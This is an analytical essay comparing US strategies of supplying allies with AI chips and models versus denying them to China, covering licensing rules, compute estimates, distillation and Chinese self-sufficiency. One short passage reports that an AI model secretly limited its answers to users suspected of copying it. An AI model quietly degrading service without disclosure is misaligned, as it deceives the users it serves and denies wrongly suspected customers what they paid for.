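# Supplying Allies with US AI or Restricting Rivals: Which Is the Stronger Strategic Tool?

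## The two strategies and what "stronger" means

American companies design nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips and build the strongest AI models. US governments have used that position in two ways, denial and allied access. Denial means keeping a rival, above all China, from obtaining AI chips, the machines that make them, computing services or models. Allied access means letting the governments, firms and citizens of friendly countries buy and use the same things. Some of these countries, such as Britain and Japan, are allies, which have a defence treaty with the United States. Others, such as India, are partners that cooperate without one. The two policies often operate together without conflict, but disputes arise when a sale to a friendly country might also help China, or when a rule aimed at China also shuts out a friendly country.

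For example, on 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department let the government of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, and a list of approved companies receive advanced AI chips without applying for permission. The companies include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42, as well as Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The department's stated reasons had little to do with AI. It cited trade, Emirati help against Iran, and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

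When advanced chips are scarce, sending them to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for other buyers. Those chips may also end up serving China. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, warns that a host government could steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or even seize the data centre, and that Chinese spies would find it easier to work in the Gulf than in the United States. The standard reply is that if Washington refuses, Chinese companies will build there instead.

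Anyone planning a data centre on American chips also has to judge reliability, meaning how likely it is that access, once given, will last. The UAE's status rests on a Commerce Department regulation, which the department can change quickly. On 16 November 2026 it filed a rule requiring permission for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

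### The AI stack

AI services are built in layers, from chips through data centres and cloud services to models and applications. What a government can supply or withhold differs a good deal between layers.

The United States cannot restrict China's access to chip-making machines alone, because Dutch and Japanese firms also sell China key equipment. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) reports that the senators behind an April 2026 bill therefore wanted those two governments to match tighter US limits. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips, but factories in Taiwan make many of them. US law reaches those factories through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreigners make with American technology. Washington can therefore refuse a chip sale, cap the number sold, or attach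 conditions, but it has much less control once the chips have arrived.

Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power ("compute") from data centres around the world. Through this remote access, a Chinese firm can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without importing any. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. So an Emirati data centre that buys its chips freely would still need a licence to rent that much capacity to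 a Chinese company.

A developer can supply a model as a file of weights or as a service over the internet. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware, and once the developer publishes them, as with an open-weight model, nobody can withhold them. If the developer keeps the weights and only answers requests online, it can cut off a user, or a whole country, within hours. This online access is the easiest kind to give and to take back. In June 2026 a US order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most cyber-capable models and forced a worldwide shutdown, which lasted 18 days according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* (2026).

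Britain had a similar but milder experience that autumn. In late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them for dangers. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the White House argued that the first safety checks should happen in America because the developers are American. The request was enough to interrupt a close ally's access. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House had reversed the decision by 11 October, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

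The United States has less to withhold at the top of the stack, and it has gaps of its own. *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to advanced wireless network equipment, where the United States needs Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung to meet demand for trusted suppliers.

### How an export licence works

The main legal tool is the export licence, which is permission from the Commerce Department to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign destination or person. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and keeps a list of controlled items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on why the item is on the list and where it is going.

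If an export needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application, and each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. Disagreements go up through a dispute process. BIS may check the buyer before it issues the licence and inspect again after delivery.

The review policy, which sets whether officials lean toward approving or denying applications, strongly affects what companies can export. Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as an effective ban. BIS then made sales possible, without any change to the statute, by moving the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States tests them first. According to the Congressional Research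 Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the government paired this change with a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the country.

The system also has limited staff. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that the part of BIS that reviews licences had 218 funded positions in 2024, up from 217 in 2013, although BIS reported a much heavier workload in recent years. Officials elsewhere in government told the auditors that BIS had sometimes dropped agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

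### Control, diffusion and leverage

In December 2024, after dozens of interviews, Winter-Levy sorted the people shaping this debate into three camps, and admitted that the sorting was crude.

Supporters of *control* would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of countries: Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps a few other rich democracies. India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the UAE would be left out. The best-known case for this is a 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected AI to upend the balance of power within a few years. If that is right, even a short lead matters a lot, and it would be reckless to put the hardware where a foreign ruler could seize it. Some supporters also argue that each additional country at the frontier intensifies the race to build advanced AI, and that countries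 in a race cut corners on safety.

Supporters of *diffusion* want the US to sell its AI widely and quickly. Changing cloud provider is expensive, so the first supplier in a market tends to stay there. Supporters also usually expect AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, so they think the country that uses it most widely will gain more than the country that invents it first. Many of them have products to sell, as Winter-Levy noted, but that does not make the argument wrong.

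Supporters of *leverage* would treat access as something to trade. In the narrow version, which Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI have advocated, a country gets chips if it protects model weights, reports AI incidents and checks who is renting its data centres. In the wide version, Washington could ask for almost anything, from dropping the Chinese supplier Huawei to votes at the United Nations. It is hard to judge what access is worth to the other side, and a government that misjudges it either gives away a strategic technology by asking too little or sends the buyer to China by asking too much.

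Bargaining also takes time. Microsoft waited months for licences to equip its project with G42, even after G42 had reportedly sold its Chinese holdings and removed its Huawei equipment. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Beijing cited the delay as proof of American unreliability. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that dozens of such negotiations, involving thousands of licensing decisions, would overwhelm the bureaucracy and could accidentally shut off exports. The flat headcount reported by GAO makes that warning credible.

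Even the control camp would supply close treaty allies. The three camps disagree mainly about partners and swing states, so the choice between supplying and denying AI is largely about countries like the UAE, India and Brazil. In 2026 the White House was stricter than any of the camps when it asked companies to keep new models from British testers. Winter-Levy had predicted that a stark demonstration of a new AI capability would strengthen the case for control. That demonstration may have been Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which The Next Web reported found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours during a government test.

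### Both aims in one plan

US policy since 2025 has used both tools. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, committed the Trump administration to exporting the "full AI technology stack" to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It called failing to meet these countries' demand an "unforced error" that would push them towards rivals. Under this form of export promotion, the government selects packages from groups of companies, then helps to sell them with diplomacy and public finance.

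The same chapter of the plan contains a programme of denial. It includes features that would reveal a chip's location, closer monitoring of countries through which chips leak to China, and new controls on the components of chip-making machines, many of which neither the United States nor its allies then restricted. The plan says allies should adopt matching controls and should not "backfill", meaning sell China what American firms may not. If they do, it recommends using secondary tariffs and the foreign direct product rule. Some of the allies the plan wants to supply with American AI are therefore also targets of its restrictions.

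CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, described only half of the plan in calling it a turn from restricting AI exports to promoting them. President Biden's last major export measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, had proposed worldwide limits on chip sales and angered allies. The plan also aims to protect sensitive technology, and BIS (2026) again paired that aim with global adoption of American technology when it announced the November rule on remote access.

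That rule shows how the aims can conflict. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) recommended concentrating promotion on a few emerging markets: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Sixteen months later, Brazil and Indonesia were on the list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips. The damage may be smaller than it looks, because the rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. US cloud companies can therefore still build there, and Carnegie had advised putting cloud services and models first anyway. The firms that lose out are local ones that want to own their chips.

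### Four measures of strength

Whether supplying allies or restricting rivals is the stronger tool depends on the goal. Four measures cover most of what people in this debate mean by "stronger."

1. **The lead over the rival.** How far ahead of China's best AI is America's best? Denial can widen this gap even if the United States gains nothing.
2. **The combined capability of the coalition.** How much computing power, and how good a set of models, can the United States and its friends use between them?
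3. **Influence over other countries' choices.** Whose technology do they buy, whose standards do they follow, and do they help to enforce controls on China?
4. **Cost and durability.** What does the policy cost in sales and goodwill, and how long does it work before the rival or the customer finds a way round it?

The first two can lead to different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose a strict policy keeps China's computing power low but discourages friendly buyers, while a generous one equips those buyers but lets some of the benefit leak to China.

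| Units of compute | Strict policy | Generous policy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 60 |
| Allies and partners | 15 | 35 |
| China | 15 | 25 |
| US lead over China | 45 | 35 |
| Coalition total | 75 | 95 |
| Coalition total minus China | 60 | 70 |
| Coalition total divided by China | 5.0 | 3.8 |

The strict policy wins on the American lead and the generous one on the coalition's total. Even "coalition against China" has no single answer, since the generous policy gives the larger difference and the strict one the larger ratio. Much depends on leakage. Here China gains one unit for every two that go to friends. If it gained only one in five, the ratios would be equal, and below that the generous policy would win on every line except the American lead. (The example also assumes that friends' chips do not come out of American data centres, which in a shortage they might.)

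Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that selling China cutting-edge chips was like selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). His argument is about the lead. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* objects that the controls have sped up China's drive to make its own chips, which is an argument about durability. Both could be right, since a policy can widen the gap this year and also shorten how long it lasts.

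Advocates of supply also measure strength in different ways. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) is about how democracies can pull ahead together, so it counts a data centre in an allied country as a gain in itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* focuses on influence, and argues for getting American technology and standards into treaty allies and swing states before a credible alternative exists. Microsoft told Congress, in testimony published as *Winning the AI race*, that the race requires diffusion as well as innovation. Microsoft sells cloud services abroad, so one would expect it to favour this measure.

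The choice of measure often depends on how soon someone expects AI to settle the balance of power. Those who expect it within three years will care about the US lead and hardly at all about whether China has its own chip industry by 2035. If they expect it to take decades, they will worry about that chip industry and about which supplier Brazil and Indonesia have grown used to by then.

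## How denying China computing power works and what it has achieved

Denial is mainly a way to protect the American lead over China. The argument is that if fewer advanced chips reach China, its companies will have less compute for training models, for the many smaller experiments that show which training methods work, and for inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Companies short of compute should build weaker models, or equally good ones later, and those models should attract fewer users and do less for the Chinese armed forces.

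Any of these links can fail. China can make its own chips, smuggle American ones or rent them abroad. A company short of compute can serve fewer customers for a few months and use the freed chips for training. Better methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute, and a developer can train on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut known as distillation. A weaker model can still win users if it is cheap enough or free to download.

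The link between denying computing power and limiting military power is probably the weakest. *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, lists command and control, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks among the military uses of AI. But an army can take chips from commercial users, and it needs far fewer to run a model than a company needs to train one. Nearly all the public evidence about denial concerns commercial models.

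### Four years of changing rules

The first controls, in October 2022, covered AI chips and the technology for making them. The Biden administration later extended them to less advanced chips, to more countries and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 too, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss, according to *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a paper from the think tank ITIF that is critical of the whole policy.

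The administration reversed the H20 restrictions within months. In December 2025 it said it would also let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had defended the April restrictions by citing bipartisan concern about what happens to such chips once they are in China. AI Frontiers remarked that this concern seemed to have been pushed aside.

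The move to case-by-case licensing in January 2026 put the H200 decision into effect. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. But Beijing wanted Chinese firms to depend less on American technology and withheld approval for large-scale imports, so by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several big internet companies still obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

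The November rule on remote access had appeared the day before. At the end of the month, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that controls would tighten again if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*). Because the controls have changed so often since 2022, they are not really one policy, which makes their effects harder to measure.

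### What China can make

Huawei makes China's leading AI chip, the Ascend. AI Frontiers put its 2025 output at about 805,000 chips, but the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's largest showpiece, a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

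Opinions differ about the quality of Huawei's chips. In 2025 ITIF cited analysts who expected the new Ascend 910C to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70% of the cost. But by Huawei's own published schedule, it will have no rival to the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and memory is what Huawei lacks. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, which makes training on Ascend chips slower and more expensive.

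Chinese sources prefer to cite total manufacturing capacity. Tao reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could process about 1.12 million wafers a month in September 2026, up about 10% from 1.02 million a year earlier. But the count includes wafers for every kind of chip, and most of them have nothing to do with AI.

### How much compute each side has

The ratio of American to Chinese compute varies considerably with how it is counted. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time, while five American companies owned over 70%. This count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI also used customs records to work out where chips ended up, and found that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to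 the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use computing power equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate is meant to cover all computing power that China buys, makes, smuggles in or rents, and it is roughly an eighth of a world total of 20 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst, who had not seen the first figure, worked from Chinese users' demand and also got about 2.8 million, but admitted to a good deal of guessing and warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

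By all these measures, the United States has several times as much compute as China. China's falling share of owned chips is the clearest sign that the first step, limiting its access to chips, has worked, though part of the decline is due to how fast American companies have been buying them.

### The lag that compute implies

A simple formula turns the compute ratio into time. Suppose the compute in the leader's biggest training runs grows by a factor *g* every year, and the rival always has 1/*R* as much. The rival reaches the leader's present level once growth has made up the factor *R*, so *g* raised to the power of the lag equals *R*. Taking logarithms gives

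lag in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*).

With *R* = 10 and *g* = 4.5, the lag is 2.30 / 1.50, or about 1.5 years.

Training figures compiled by Epoch AI allow a more current estimate of *g*. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or about 4-fold a year. Epoch gives no training figure for later leading models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so this estimate is about as recent as possible.

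| Way of counting Chinese compute | *R* | Implied lag with *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own | 14 | 23 months |
| Chips located in China | 7 | 17 months |
| All usable chips, ChinaTalk's central estimate | 5 | 14 months |
| All usable chips, top of ChinaTalk's range | 3 | 10 months |

(The last two rows take American compute as 72% of the 20 million. Some of the chips China rents are in American data centres, so the true ratio is a little lower.)

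The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of a policy change. At *g* = 4, halving China's compute adds six months to its lag. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would increase ChinaTalk's central estimate by about a fifth and shorten the lag by a little under two months. The effect is modest for such a bitterly contested sale, but a single laboratory that got most of the chips would benefit much more.

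A longer lag in time does not necessarily mean a wider gap in ability. If growth in American computing power slowed to a doubling each year, an *R* of 7 would imply a lag of almost three years, but China would still have the same fraction of American computing power. Epoch AI thinks such a slowdown is possible once the top laboratories use a large part of the world's chips and can no longer grow faster than total chip production.

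### The gap between actual models

The real gap is much shorter than 17 months. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* cited estimates that put China's best models three to eight months behind. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has stayed between four and 14 months.

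A month after the June estimate, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. But American and British government testers placed it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire concluded that China was staying six to eight months behind and not falling further back.

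Some estimates give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret because a 3% lead might represent a few weeks of progress or a year, depending on how hard the last few points are to gain. Stanford University's AI Index found the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and described the gap as "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, using another ranking, found an average gap of 10 to 15% over the year before June, when it fell to 6%, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

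Even estimates in months depend on the method. Scores jump from one release to the next, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching it to the American model just above underestimates the lag, matching it to the one just below overestimates it, and fitting a smooth curve through each country's results is probably better. American laboratories also tend to hold back their most hazardous models until they have safeguards ready, so the gap between what the two sides possess may be wider than the gap between what they have released.

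Still, no reasonable choice of method turns six or seven months into 17. Something must be making up for the missing chips.

### Why the gap is smaller than the formula implies

Smuggled and rented chips account for part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's compute. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much China rents. A May 2026 blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

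But for chips alone to explain a six-month lag, the formula requires China to have half as much compute as the United States. The top of ChinaTalk's range is only a third. The upper limit for rented chips would be enough, but that figure is nearly half of the world's AI compute.

National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute goes into any one model. Epoch AI calculates that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, so a Chinese company could in principle match an American one by obtaining a large enough share of China's chips. The training figures suggest that the Chinese company Moonshot instead came close to American models with far less compute. It trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is less than a hundredth of what xAI had used for Grok 4, and a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 more than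 two years earlier. Yet Kimi scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, against 147 for Grok 4 and 126 for GPT-4. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145 in April 2025, so Kimi was about seven months behind.

Better methods must explain much of this. By 2025 developers everywhere had learned to get far more out of each calculation than OpenAI could in 2023. Within the United States, for example, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 on the index with roughly an eighth of the training compute, though Epoch labels both compute figures speculative. Chinese firms may have had an extra reason to use compute efficiently. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts see efficiency as part of the explanation, and Bloomberg Intelligence describes the Chinese approach as leaner, with some loss of performance.

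The formula leaves these improvements out. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and that both countries learn them at the same time. Useful compute then grows by a factor of 12 a year (4 × 3) instead of 4. With *R* at 7, the lag drops from 17 months to a little over nine. Shared progress would remove most of the discrepancy, even without counting distillation. If Chinese laboratories learn new methods late, they lose part of this benefit.

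#### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model on them. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Distillation appeals to companies with few chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can train on it many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports this example, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

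Commercial campaigns are far larger. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models and linked them to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). McGuire notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask what it is. Distillation is not illegal, and developers use it widely, including on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

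Distillation also has limits. A student model cannot acquire all of its teacher's abilities, and because distillation replaces only part of the training process, the developer still needs chips for the rest of training and for running the finished model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

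A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic agreed with the official, but Anthropic sells the models in question and was lobbying for tighter export controls at the time.

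Researchers at DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, estimated internally in October 2026 that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost distillation completely, which makes distillation worth three to six months to them. This is a rough estimate from one company, but it was not made for public argument. If it is about right, distillation explains a good part of China's present position, but even without it the lag would be nine months, well short of the 17 that the compute ratio implies.

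### Delayed models in late 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, denial seemed to have limited China's compute without much affecting its models. Then several Chinese companies began to lose ground. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers under pressure from both the US government and their American competitors. CNBC reported on 29 November that together these pressures could widen the gap through 2027.

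The details come mostly from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) and from an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*).

| Company | Reported effect | Cause given | Status at the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Partly better safeguards against distillation | Happened |
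| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 may slip to early 2027 or later | The November rule | Forecast |
| Moonshot | Time between major models may double from six months to a year or more | Complete loss of overseas compute | Forecast |
| DeepSeek | Lag may grow to nine months | Complete loss of distillation | Forecast |
| Tencent | Next model delayed | Chip controls, according to the analyst | Announced |
| Alibaba | Cloud growth to slow until 2028 | Chip controls, according to the analyst | Announced |

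GLM-5.5 was due in November and the rule took effect on the 19th, so the rule can hardly have caused the first delay. The safeguards are a more likely cause, though only one anonymous source named them, and only as part of the reason. Almost all claims about the new rule's effects are still forecasts. Moonshot has begun to lose compute, having cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, but the effect on its models is not yet known.

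The cases of Tencent and Alibaba are less clear evidence about chip controls than they seem, because Beijing's own policy caused part of the shortage. Both companies were on Washington's approved list for the H200. If China had let in the chips waiting in Hong Kong, its companies would have had a good deal more compute this autumn.

Nobody can divide the delay neatly between chips and distillation, because each can partly replace the other. When American models refuse to answer, a company with plenty of chips can generate its own training data and run more experiments. Good access to American models, in turn, lets a company manage with fewer chips. Taking away both should therefore cause a longer delay than the sum of the delays from taking away each alone. McGuire similarly advises that since the United States probably cannot stop distillation entirely, it should make the rest of training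 as hard as possible by cutting off compute.

Z.AI has already tried to work around the problem. Its GLM-5.4, which came out on 23 November, reuses a 750-billion-parameter model that the company already had. According to Z.AI, changes to the design let it match rivals of two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, the delay to GLM-5.5 matters less than it appears to.

The safeguards can also harm legitimate customers. Anthropic apologised in June 2026 after it emerged that its Fable 5 model had been limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy it. Because users weren't told about the limits, a customer who was wrongly suspected would get a worse product without knowing it.

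### Running the models

A shortage of chips still matters after a model is trained. Kimi K3 is free to download, but it is too large for an ordinary computer and has to run on specialised data-centre chips, almost all of which are designed by American firms. Its developer, Moonshot, charges $3 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to use it. That is more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models cost, whereas earlier Chinese models competed largely on price. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. This gap may be due as much to Chinese firms giving models away as to any lack of chips.

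Chinese chips can help more with inference than with training. Tao quotes Chinese analysts who say that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips already handle many inference tasks, and a widely used open-source program now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei Ascend configurations. One of the analysts, Xiang Ligang, conceded that the gap between the top US and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. He expects China to do better at making practical AI cheap and widely available, and chip controls are less able to prevent that.

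### The self-sufficiency objection

ITIF says the controls on AI chips have failed from the first day and do more harm than the problem they were meant to solve. It agrees that the United States should keep advanced AI chips out of Chinese weapons but objects to closing the whole Chinese market. It argues that chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for the next generation of products because the American market is too small to support them alone. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had billions of dollars in sales at stake when he made a similar argument in April 2026. He said that giving up China was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

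The revenue argument is weaker during a shortage. American AI companies have been competing with foreign buyers for chips, so Nvidia can usually sell a chip elsewhere if it cannot sell it in China. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China, which is why banning it cost so much. If supply caught up with demand, the argument would become stronger.

ITIF also claims that controls push China to replace American suppliers sooner. In 2019 Huawei had its Ascend chip made in Taiwan. American restrictions forced it to move production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version there. Chinese buyers who could no longer count on Nvidia gave Huawei a market. Purchase figures partly support this claim. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, at least by the chips' rated speed, after official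 Nvidia exports paused.

However, Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. By ITIF's own figures, China set up a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules. It added a second of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The third was much the largest, which fits ITIF's view that the controls sped up China's push for self-sufficiency, but the second had also been larger than the first.

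The H200 affair is a better test, because this time Washington offered the chips and Beijing turned most of them away even though Chinese companies were short of compute. This counts against the idea that selling chips to China keeps it dependent. A critic could reply that Beijing had learned from years of sudden bans not to rely on American supply. That may well be true, but then renewed sales would not undo the damage.

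China also remains far from meeting its own needs. Of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024 that AI Frontiers cites, 100 were trained on American hardware. Huawei leads Nvidia within China, but in a market that has had very few imports. If Epoch is right that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 without foreign memory, a self-sufficient China will have much less compute than American companies for some years. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, thinks a long halt in H200 sales would speed up the move to domestic chips. That seems likely for inference, but for training the largest models, the evidence so far favours the supporters of controls.

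The memory forecast depends on whether other controls, on components and chipmaking machines, hold. ITIF supports limits on the machines and credits the Biden administration with persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced equipment. It considers these restrictions far more effective than blocking sales of finished chips.

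## Why restrictions on China depend on other countries

The United States needs Dutch and Japanese help to keep China from making advanced chips. It also needs help from the countries where American chips are installed to keep China from smuggling or renting them.

### Chip-making machines

If Washington had restricted sales of chipmaking machines alone, Chinese factories could have replaced many American machines with Japanese ones and kept buying from the Dutch company ASML. A chip factory prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, then etches, coats and inspects the wafer. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strong in etching, coating and inspection. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the next most advanced printing machines, called "immersion" machines. Tokyo Electron,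 also Japanese, supplies most of the equipment that applies and develops the light-sensitive coating.

The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. The US controls of October 2022 went much further, and for some months they restricted American firms more tightly than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. In January 2023 the three governments reached an agreement but never published its text. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September.

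Washington then tightened the rules without waiting for its allies. In October 2023 it claimed authority over some older ASML machines because they contain American parts, and a year later the Dutch government took over licensing them. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US law to more chip-making equipment built abroad. The rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. Washington can withdraw an exemption, which gives the Japanese and Dutch governments a reason to keep their rules close to the American ones.

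The Dutch and Japanese governments both had a good deal to lose by restricting exports to China. China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Japan's carmakers need Chinese minerals, and Japanese officials worried that Beijing would cut them off. The worry was reasonable. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would require licences. The United States was asking its allies to give up sales and risk retaliation, mainly to protect an American lead.

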